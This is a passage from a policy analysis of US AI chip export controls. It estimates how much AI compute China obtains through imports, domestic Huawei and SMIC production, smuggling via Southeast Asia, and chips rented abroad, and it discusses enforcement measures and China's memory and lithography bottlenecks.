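Kumar would require any system for controlling chips to classify countries on a public and principled basis, give those countries a real say in setting the criteria, and include some procedure for review. Kumar concedes that such a system would still sort countries, which was part of the original objection. Technologically powerful states would also have the most influence over which criteria counted as principled.

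The concession rules out the simplest complaint, that sorting countries is unjust in itself. Any control treats some buyers differently from others, unless it bans sales to everyone. Kumar's remaining, more modest claim is that shared rules negotiated with the affected states are better than none. Kumar cites the 1996 change from a Cold War export-control bloc to the Wassenaar Arrangement as an imperfect improvement, because more states took part and the control lists were public.

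Public criteria would help even if powerful states wrote most of them. If Malaysia knew it was on the list because a certain number of chips had gone missing, it could dispute the number, or inspect its data centers and ask to be removed. It can do neither if the real reason is its friendly relations with China.

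## How much restricted computing power reaches China

Nobody knows exactly how many restricted chips have been diverted to China through Malaysia or other countries, and cloud companies rarely disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. But the amount matters both to whether the controls work and to whether they are fair. If Chinese companies can get most of the computing power they want, the controls can do little to slow China's frontier AI. If few chips pass through Malaysia, the United States has little reason to burden honest Malaysian buyers.

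### Four sources of compute

Chinese companies import chips legally, buy them from Chinese makers or smugglers, and rent chips that stay in other countries. The first part of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimates all four sources and puts the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e), with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central estimate is roughly an eighth of the world's AI compute.

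| Source | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 32% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million | 16% |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 36% |

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Almost half of that computing power comes from H20s. China bought about 1.5 million of them before April 2025, which count as only 224,000 H100e. But according to ChinaTalk, an H20, with its fast memory, may be better than an H100 at running a trained model. The table therefore understates how much H20s help Chinese companies serve their users.

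ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese companies rent by adding up the clusters abroad that they are known or thought to use, including a large one for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor, and then raising the total to allow for undiscovered clusters. Most of this renting was legal before the November 2026 rule. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use the rented chips for large training runs, because of the delay in communicating with distant data centers. That seems a weak reason, since the chips mainly exchange data with one another inside the data center during training, and a fraction of a second's delay in sending progress reports to China matters little. Chinese limits on sending user data abroad may be a bigger obstacle.

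Other estimates of China's share of world compute differ from this one because they count different chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) gives Chinese companies just over 5% at the end of 2025, but it leaves out smuggled and rented chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 has ended up in China. This figure comes from customs records and Chinese production, so it can include chips that entered without an American licence, but not chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

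The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* checks the total by estimating how much compute China's AI services need. Answering users would take the equivalent of 237,000 H100s running constantly. If chips in service are busy 55% of the time, that requires about 431,000 H100e, and training adds 128,000, for a total of 559,000. ChinaTalk assumes that only 20% of all the chips China has acquired are in use at any moment, because others are in transit, in reserve or waiting for the next training run. Dividing 559,000 by 20% gives about 2.8 million H100e, the same as the first total.

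The match depends on ChinaTalk's assumption that 20% of the chips are in use, which it based partly on conversations with experts. If the share were 10%, the total would be 5.6 million, and at 30% it would be 1.9 million. The two totals show that 2.8 million is plausible, but the second adds little precision to the first.

### How Epoch AI estimates smuggling

The most detailed estimate of smuggling is Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026). It covers only chips that physically entered China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI combined two estimates of that quantity, one based on the chips that left lawful supply chains and the other on the chips on sale inside China.

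The diversion estimate starts with a database of 12 alleged cases from indictments and news investigations, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up almost 90% of the compute, one involving the American server maker Supermicro (about 141,000 H100e) and the other involving the Singapore company Megaspeed (about 111,000 H100e).

Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department charged three men tied to Supermicro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the men's scheme sent $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary company and that most went on to China. In the indictment, they trace $510 million worth to China in April and May 2025. Grunewald gives a reason to doubt that the intermediary kept the servers. A Bangkok company reportedly received at least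 about $2.5 billion worth, which would need more than 100 megawatts of data center capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred.

Some allegations may be false or exaggerated, and some of the chips may never have reached China. Epoch AI therefore assumes that about 80% of the reporting is accurate. It also counts between half and all of the Supermicro servers, and allows that Megaspeed may have diverted nothing.

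To account for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI assumes in its middle case that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling. It bases this on research into tax evasion, where the detection rate is about 25%, and corporate fraud, where it is about 33%. Epoch AI considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because an investigator who catches a company once can also examine its earlier shipments.

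The estimate of total smuggling depends heavily on the share that investigators are assumed to have found. Suppose that 150,000 H100e of the alleged chips really reached China. If investigators found 80% of all smuggling, the true total would be about 188,000 H100e (150,000 ÷ 0.8). It would be 600,000 if they found 25%, and 1.5 million, or eight times the first figure, if they found only 10%.

Epoch AI ran many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs. The median estimate for the diversion side was about 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch's report gives a detection-rate range of 10–80% in its main text but 10–60% in a footnote. In the example above, a maximum detection rate of 60% would raise the lowest total from 188,000 to 250,000.

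The resale estimate is based on the number of sellers in China rather than a detection rate for smuggling cases. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, so sellers can advertise. In 2024 *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors, and *The New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI multiplies the number of sellers, probably between 38 and 150 that year, by the number of chips each sold, which could be from about 200 to 12,000. For example, 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each would have sold 120,000. Epoch AI then adds an estimate for buyers who arrange their own imports. The median for 2024 and 2025 together is about 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

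Epoch AI combines the two estimates by taking a weighted average of their simulated results, with more weight on diversion because the indictments give specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This median is closer to the resale estimate despite the weighting because both sets of simulations include a few very large results that raise the averages.

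The low end of the combined interval, 290,000, is higher than the low end of either estimate alone. Averaging narrows the range when the estimates' errors are unrelated, because an estimate that is too low is often offset by one that is too high. Here the errors may be related, because both estimates rely on investigative reporting and share several cases. Supermicro servers also turned up in the *Financial Times* investigation that Epoch AI used for the resale market. The real uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat wider than the combined interval.

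At the median estimate, smuggled chips would account for about 3% of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as the American developer xAI had at the time. They would also account for about a third of the compute in China, or a little under a quarter if ChinaTalk's estimate of rented compute is included.

### How the estimates compare

Two earlier estimates are somewhat lower, though all three ranges overlap.

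| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Chips smuggled in 2025 | Total through 2025 (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | About 140,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | Uses the CNAS figure | 216,000 | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 280,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from the kinds of chips. Epoch AI estimates about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a similar number of chips adds up to more compute.

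The agreement between the three estimates is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and Epoch AI based its resale model on CNAS's. A mistake in how CNAS estimated sales per seller would affect all three.

New cases have also tended to push the estimates up. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro charges became public. In November, Grunewald cited a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive had helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips into China, more than Epoch AI's whole database contains. The report relied on two people who know the executive, and it is unclear how much these shipments overlap with cases in the database. If most of them are new, Epoch AI was right to assume that investigators had missed most of the trade.

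The highest figure comes from SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip industry. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) write in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a total power demand of more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. Power is hard to convert into computing because newer chips do more with each watt, but the Supermicro servers offer a rough guide. They represent about 141,000 H100e and would need a little over 100 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would be about 2 million H100e, above Epoch AI's upper limit, though it would be less if many of the chips were older. The SemiAnalysis figure dates from late 2026, so it can include most of a year of smuggling that Epoch AI's does not. It is also harder to check than Epoch AI's because SemiAnalysis keeps much of its data for paying customers.

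Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute. ChinaTalk's medians give a similar share, 52%. Grunewald also co-wrote the CNAS estimate, so his figure is not fully independent either. The share does not depend heavily on the amount of smuggling, because China rents so much compute. If only 194,000 H100e were smuggled, the low end of ChinaTalk's range, smuggled and rented chips would still make up 47% of the total.

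Amodei predicted that China could smuggle tens of thousands of chips but not millions. Tens of thousands was too low, since even the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 is about 211,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks it is possible but unlikely that smugglers moved more than a million through 2025, while the SemiAnalysis figure could imply more than a million for late 2026.

The share of world compute will also go out of date quickly, because the world's stock grows about 3.3-fold each year (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). If smuggling had stopped at the end of 2025, the 660,000 H100e already in China would have fallen from 3% of the world's compute to about 1% a year later. Smugglers have to bring in far more each year to keep China's share from falling.

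### Why trade statistics mislead

Customs records cover every declared shipment, so they seem to offer an alternative to this guesswork. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. If the whole $3.2 billion gap consisted of servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100e, well within Epoch AI's total for all routes.

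But countries often record the same shipment differently. Nanos and colleagues point out that China's customs service records where goods were made, while Taiwan's records where they are sent. If a factory in Taiwan sends a server to Malaysia and a company there resells it to China, Taiwan records an export to Malaysia and China records an import from Taiwan. The two countries' figures will not match, even though both are accurate. This helps explain how China's reported server imports from Taiwan can be 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. A server made in Malaysia that reaches China through Hong Kong could likewise add to the gap that Juniewicz found.

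The records also combine AI servers with ordinary ones, which anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues try to separate the two by price. The servers that reached China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. The researchers count at least $11 billion of suspicious trade in 2026. Price is better evidence than a mismatch between two countries' totals, but it cannot show whether a server had a licence, so the 2026 figure may include some of the H200s that Washington allowed.

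Trade statistics can also miss smuggling because a false customs declaration puts the goods in another category. The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), which gives the value in Singapore dollars, describes 72 server units falsely declared as computer components. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reports another false declaration in October. Each shipment was worth less than 1% of the gap that Juniewicz found, so either customs officers catch very little of the smuggling or much of the gap has an innocent explanation.

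Procurement records provide firmer evidence, but of much smaller quantities. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. Most of the buyers had ties to China's government and defence industry. These purchases add very little to China's total computing power, but they are directly relevant to the export controls' aim of denying AI to China's military.

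### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed was one of Nvidia's biggest customers in Southeast Asia. According to Grunewald, it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, worth at least $4.6 billion, and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. Renting was generally legal because Megaspeed had its headquarters in Singapore. But Alibaba reportedly lent Megaspeed money and took its Malaysian business as collateral, which makes it harder to tell who really controlled the chips.

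In late 2025 the US government asked Nvidia to check where Megaspeed's chips were. Nvidia found about 86,000 and could not find the other 50,000. It told officials it had visited eight data center operators, but two of them later said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia later said it had visited more of Megaspeed's warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many it found there. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had "counted every one". Megaspeed has denied smuggling.

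Hanson (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony* that the Justice Department has opened a criminal investigation into possible export violations involving Megaspeed. The Commerce Department has blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including three with Megaspeed in their names. Neither step proves that the missing chips went to China. An independent check of serial numbers in the warehouses would be much better evidence than Nvidia's summary.

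If Nvidia did find nearly all of them, the total in Epoch AI's database would fall from 282,000 H100e to about 171,000, but China's total compute might change very little. Chips that Megaspeed rented to Alibaba from Malaysia would count as rented instead of smuggled. That change matters a great deal in a criminal case but much less for AI competition, because Alibaba would still have used the chips.

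Huang's account changed in early December. On 1 December he told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted in the interview that day that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Two days later, his statement for the Senate said only that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips". It also left out his earlier assurance that he believed Nvidia had complied with all export laws.

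What Huang believed matters for Nvidia's liability. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia is liable for what happens after a reseller takes over its chips only if it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them. Warning signs create a duty to ask questions, so a company cannot protect itself by ignoring them. Huang told senators that Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025 after inspections in which "they did not want us to look at some of the boxes", Mollman reports. A Republican senator has asked for the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which could show whether the company had earlier warnings.

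The testimony settles that some smuggling takes place, which Nvidia had long disputed. It reveals almost nothing about the amount.

### Can enforcement improve?

BIS has had little money for enforcement. CNAS found that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than twice the bureau's annual enforcement budget of $55 million. The bureau's whole budget was $191 million in 2025. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald think even this would not fully close the gap. They recommend methods that companies or independent auditors could carry out under the bureau's supervision.

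Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness because paperwork is the cheapest to check but also the easiest to forge. They rate on-site inspections high, but these take a lot of staff and work best for the riskiest exports. Inspections can also fail. The Supermicro indictment alleges that the defendants deceived inspectors who came to see the servers in person. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment works, as well as check its labels.

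They also give a high rating to location checks based on how long a chip takes to reply to a message. A trusted server sends the chip a request, and the chip returns an answer that only it could have produced. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but the signal's maximum speed prevents it from seeming closer.

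Location verification works with security features that Nvidia's chips already have, and the owner does not have to let anyone into the building. It gives little information about chips while they are in transit or in a warehouse, as some of Megaspeed's were. It also cannot identify who is using a chip. A chip in Malaysia that a company in Beijing rents would pass every location check, so the method does nothing about renting, which is probably China's larger source of foreign compute.

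Nvidia introduced its own tool for locating chips, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025 and announced wider use of it on 30 November 2026, the day before Huang's House interview. The Chip Security Act would legally require this kind of check, which is now voluntary. Hanson reports that Congress could attach some of its pending export control proposals to a defence bill at the end of the year.

BIS may be able to require location checks without waiting for Congress. CNAS proposed in 2025 that BIS make regular checks a condition of its export licences. That would have had a limited effect when most buyers in Southeast Asia needed no licence, but the November rule now requires one for four countries in the region and Brazil. BIS could ask a Malaysian data center to prove every month that its chips were still there. Honest buyers might prefer that to being refused a licence or waiting a long time for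 one.

A licence would achieve much less without later checks. EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026) describes Chinese financing records that list advanced Nvidia equipment at a site in Shanghai, including a server from the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. Gigabyte says it shipped the racks to Malaysia under a licence. If both the records and the company are right, the licence did not prevent the equipment from later reaching Shanghai.

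### Early effects of the November rule

Companies began to pull back before BIS published the rule. On 13 November, with new controls expected, bankers said that about half the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers had stalled (Teoh 2026, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*). Since then, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and Dell and Supermicro have told customers there that they cannot deliver existing orders. Nanos and colleagues add that some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips.

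These reports show that the rule has disrupted business in Southeast Asia, but not yet that China has less compute. Data centers that already serve large Chinese customers have until February to get a licence, and the rule does not cover chips already in China. If Chinese companies lost every chip they rent abroad, ChinaTalk's estimate of their compute would fall from 2.8 million to 1.8 million H100e. The actual loss will be smaller, because smaller rentals need no licence and BIS may approve some of the others. Nanos and colleagues also note that Chinese companies can legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

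Chinese companies that lose lawful rentals in places such as Johor could turn to smugglers, who have a strong incentive to supply them because H200 servers sell for high prices in China. Epoch AI thinks a similar shift happened in 2025, when the ban on H20 sales gave Chinese companies more reason to buy on the black market. The November rule could therefore reduce China's total compute while increasing the amount that enters illegally, so a rise in smuggling cases in 2027 would not by itself show that the rule had failed.

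## Whether China can make the chips itself

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese-made chips account for about a third of China's AI compute. They are also the source the United States can do least to cut off. Huawei designs the leading Chinese AI chips, the Ascend line, and SMIC makes the processors in China's most advanced chip factories. CXMT, the country's largest maker of ordinary computer memory, is trying to supply the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China can already make working chips, so the question is how many it can make and how good they are.

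### Printing fine patterns without EUV

A chip factory shines light through a patterned mask onto a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer lines. ASML's EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Chinese factories have none, so they use immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which send 193-nanometre light through a film of water. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026), these machines can print the features of a 28-nanometre-class chip in one exposure. Modern AI chips need the 7-nanometre class or better. (These names are labels for generations of chips and no longer measure any part of them.)

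SMIC makes up the difference with multiple patterning. With two passes, for example, a factory can print every second line, etch those lines into the wafer, then print the missing lines in the gaps. TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips this way in 2018, so the method works.

Making a layer in several passes costs more than making it in one because each pass needs its own mask, coating, exposure and etching. A machine that must expose a layer four times can process only about a quarter as many wafers. The passes also have to line up within a few nanometres, and each one can ruin chips. If every pass spoils 1% of the chips, about 90% survive ten layers made in one pass each, but only about 67% survive if each layer needs four passes.

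SMIC has taken the method further than many people expected. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) found that Huawei's newest phone processor was made with a SMIC process close to the 5-nanometre class. But Epoch AI's *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026) reports that this process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%.

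China is also trying to build the machines. In July 2026 a Shanghai company delivered its first five immersion DUV systems, and ASML's shares fell more than 7% on the news. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reports that factories have begun testing the systems on 28-nanometre chips. A month before the deliveries, Low, Turner and Dean (2026) had argued in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that China would probably not produce such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. Five machines still in testing are far from commercial scale, so the deliveries don't refute the forecast. James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*, puts Chinese production at five a year, compared with 130 for ASML.

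EUV is further off. James reports that China's prototype has not yet made any chips. In October a Chinese start-up showed a 15-watt EUV light source. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, considers it three to five years from mass production. Commercial machines use several hundred watts, because a dim source takes too long to expose each wafer. For the rest of this decade, SMIC will therefore depend mostly on the foreign DUV machines it already has and any more that the Dutch and Japanese governments let it buy.

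### How many chips SMIC wastes

SMIC does not publish its yield, the share of its chips that work. *China's largest foundry SMIC to start full-scale 5nm operation next year*, a press report reposted on the industry forum SemiWiki, forecast a yield of around 30% for SMIC's 5-nanometre process and prices 50% above TSMC's. These figures were guesses made before production began, so they are weak evidence of what SMIC achieves today.

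Yield also depends heavily on the size of the die. If defects fall at random across the wafer, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the die's area. Epoch AI takes a Huawei phone chip of 137 square millimetres and assumes that 70% of them work. That gives a D of about 0.0026, and at the same defect rate only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work.

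The formula helps explain why Huawei moved to smaller dies. Its main AI chip of 2025, the Ascend 910C, joins two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the Ascend 950 of 2026 joins two of about 400 each. At the defect rate in Epoch AI's example, this change would raise yield from 18% to 35%. Actual yields may be higher, because designers can switch off a faulty part of a die and still use the rest.

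Even a yield of 35% would probably not be Huawei's bottleneck. A standard wafer has room for about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres, so about 50 would be good, enough for 25 Ascend 950s. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.07 million of these chips in 2026, which would take about 43,000 wafers. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a *Nikkei* report that Chinese factories make a little under 20,000 advanced wafers a month, or up to 240,000 a year. Some of these are needed for phone chips and by Huawei's competitors, but the rest seem to be enough.

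The extra cost is bearable too. Epoch AI estimates that logic dies made up only 13–14% of American designers' spending on AI chip components in late 2025, while memory made up 63%. If Huawei's costs were divided similarly, paying twice as much for each logic die would raise its total component cost by about 14%. Delay may do more harm than the extra cost. The AI Track's *Huawei Could Take 60% of China's AI Chip Market* cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to make, compared with three months for a similar chip at TSMC.

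### The shortage of memory

Memory is the tightest limit. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November 2026 that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT planned to begin limited production of HBM3E, an advanced type, by the end of the year. However, *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (Reuters, 2026) reported that only 20–30% of CXMT's output was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In one test, CXMT's product performed more like the previous generation.

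Prices show how severe the shortage is. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report in The Information in which a Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. Huawei has asked some customers to find their own memory. It has also told some that its next flagship chip will mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix, which US rules forbid both companies to sell to China.

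Huawei relied on foreign parts in 2025. Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another Chinese company, Sophgo, and that Chinese firms acquired about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 controls took effect. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025) put Huawei's stock of TSMC dies at more than 2.9 million.

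That stock is probably almost gone. Epoch AI estimates that from late 2024 to the end of 2025, Huawei made roughly 300,000 older chips with one die each and 610,000 910Cs with two. Another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 would bring the total to about 2.4 million dies. If packaging ruins a fifth of the dies used, as Epoch AI assumes, Huawei would have needed about 3 million.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign memory.

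| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower non-HBM memory, probably from CXMT |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese company |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled foreign HBM |

Chips with foreign memory make up a third of the units but more than 40% of the computing power, because the 910C has a higher rated speed than the 950. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high, because Downing found no volume production by late November. Without the 240,000 chips in that figure, Huawei's total computing power would be about 14% lower.

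Huawei designed the 950PR to work around its shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). A model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer piece by piece, which requires constant access to memory. The 950PR is meant for the first stage, and Huawei keeps its HBM for chips that handle the second.

### Packaging and software

China is stronger in packaging, because foreign chip companies have sent this work to Chinese firms for decades. Huawei is counting on that strength to quadruple performance between its 950 chip and the 970, due in late 2028. Denser transistors will improve performance by a factor of only about 1.2, so larger dies and packages must provide the remaining factor of more than three. Each package will then contain more parts that can fail, and a failed package will cost more to discard.

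Huawei also connects more chips into one system, up to 8,192 in its newest design compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. Data between distant chips must pass through shared connections that may be congested, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

Huawei's software is years behind Nvidia's. Developers program Huawei's Ascend chips through CANN, its counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascends, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. DeepSeek has since optimised its V4 model for Ascend, and this kind of work helps Huawei find and fix faults. But Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years.

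### A large share of the market and a small share of the compute

Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's that of 23 million. Huawei's total is less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges. Huawei is expected to make a quarter as many chips as Nvidia (1.5 million against 5.9 million), but its Ascend 950 does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which dates from 2022, and most of Nvidia's output now consists of much faster chips. Huawei's weaker software probably makes the real gap larger. The gap is smaller for work that depends on memory bandwidth, in which the Ascend 950DT roughly equals the H100.

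Forecasts of market share seem more favorable to Chinese suppliers. TrendForce's *China's CSPs and OEMs likely to Actively Procure H200* (2025) predicted in December that they would take about half of China's high-end AI chip market in 2026. By the following August, TrendForce's *China's Aggressive Push for High-End AI Chip Autonomy* (2026) had raised the forecast to nearly 90%.

Both can be true because Nvidia sells most of its chips outside China. If Chinese companies together make 1.8 million H100e in 2026, about twice Huawei's output, and that is 90% of what China buys, the whole market is 2 million H100e, or less than 9% of what Nvidia makes. The domestic share can also rise without any increase in Chinese production. If foreign companies sold 1.8 million H100e in China too, the domestic share would be 50%. If Beijing then blocked most of those imports, as it did when it held back the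 H200, the share would approach 90%, but Chinese buyers would have far less compute.

The figures also depend on which chips the analysts count. *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market as Nvidia's lead shrinks* (Pan and Chen, 2026) cites data from the research firm IDC showing that Chinese companies shipped 1.65 million AI cards in 2025, 41% of the total. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts 2.12 million high-end chips for 2026, an increase of 136%, which implies about 900,000 in 2025. Neither count includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

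### Did the controls cause the drive for self-sufficiency?

China's effort to build its own chip industry began long before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan. Made in China 2025, an industrial plan published the following year, aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70% of the country's core components and basic materials by 2025. The memory chipmaker CXMT was founded in 2016, and Huawei released CANN, its software for programming AI chips, in 2018. By 2021, SMIC was shipping a simple 7-nanometre-class chip for bitcoin mining.

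The controls may still have sped up China's chip spending. The fund's second round, in 2019, was about 47% larger than the first, and its third, in 2024, was 69% larger than the second, at 344 billion yuan. The faster growth fits the idea that the controls increased spending, but three rounds are too few to establish a trend. US restrictions also influenced the 2019 round, since Washington had cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019.

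Purchasing changed more clearly, and not only among the private companies that turned to Huawei. Pan and Chen report that many of the computing centres local governments built in 2025 came with implicit directives to "buy Chinese". AnySilicon reports that Chinese customers provided 90.2% of SMIC's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, up from 84.1% a year earlier. But much of that revenue comes from ordinary chips, and tariffs could also have driven foreign customers away.

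Chinese toolmakers have grown too. James writes that they now outsell KLA in etching and deposition, the steps that remove and add material on a wafer. But KLA specialises in inspection, so outselling Lam Research or Applied Materials would be more significant.

Comparing the years before and after 2022 cannot separate the effect of the controls from that of Beijing's own policy, which also became more ambitious. A better test would compare products that Beijing was equally eager to replace with domestic ones, but only some of which the United States restricted. If Chinese suppliers gained market share at the same pace in both groups before a control and faster in the restricted group afterwards, the control probably caused the difference.

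Hybrid bonding tools, which join stacked chips directly through their copper contacts, provide a small version of this test. American rules leave many of them unrestricted, and Chinese companies still buy them abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese factories evidently keep buying foreign tools when they can, which suggests they would have bought fewer Chinese tools without the controls. But some companies may be stockpiling because they expect new restrictions. Fear of future controls also encourages companies to replace foreign products that are still unrestricted, so the comparison would tend to understate how much the controls increase purchases of Chinese tools.

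It is harder to tell whether export controls prompted China's work on advanced memory. CXMT began work on HBM3E as early as 2024, perhaps before the United States restricted HBM that December. It may have expected the restriction or simply wanted part of a profitable market.

The controls probably increased demand for Chinese chips and tools while making it harder for Chinese factories to meet that demand. Huawei has more customers than it would have had, but its chips are slower. So far the effect on supply seems larger, since without the controls SMIC could have used EUV machines for years and Huawei could have kept ordering from TSMC.

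### Why the bottleneck may last

According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese companies can make for Huawei, and its chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's. Multiplied together, these gaps put Nvidia's output of computing power at nearly 200 times what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. By 2028 the memory gap should shrink to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but the gap in computing per gigabyte should widen to nine times. Huawei would then make the equivalent of about 1 million H100s a year without foreign HBM, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output.

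Smuggling would make little difference. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much HBM as Chinese companies supplied in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11%. Huawei also plans to stack layers of logic to get around SMIC's limits, but its first AI chip of this kind is due in 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with much denser transistors.

This argument depends on Nvidia keeping to its 2028 schedule and on China being unable to make advanced lithography machines in quantity before the 2030s. Low and colleagues forecast that Chinese EUV machines will not reach commercial scale until the late 2030s.

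### Why it may break

Forecasters have underestimated Huawei before. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, called an output of 800,000 chips in 2025 a "very aggressive" assumption, but IDC counted 812,000. SemiAnalysis expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to cut production to about 300,000 in 2026 unless CXMT or smugglers filled the gap. Epoch AI now expects five times that many, largely because Huawei found a use for slower memory.

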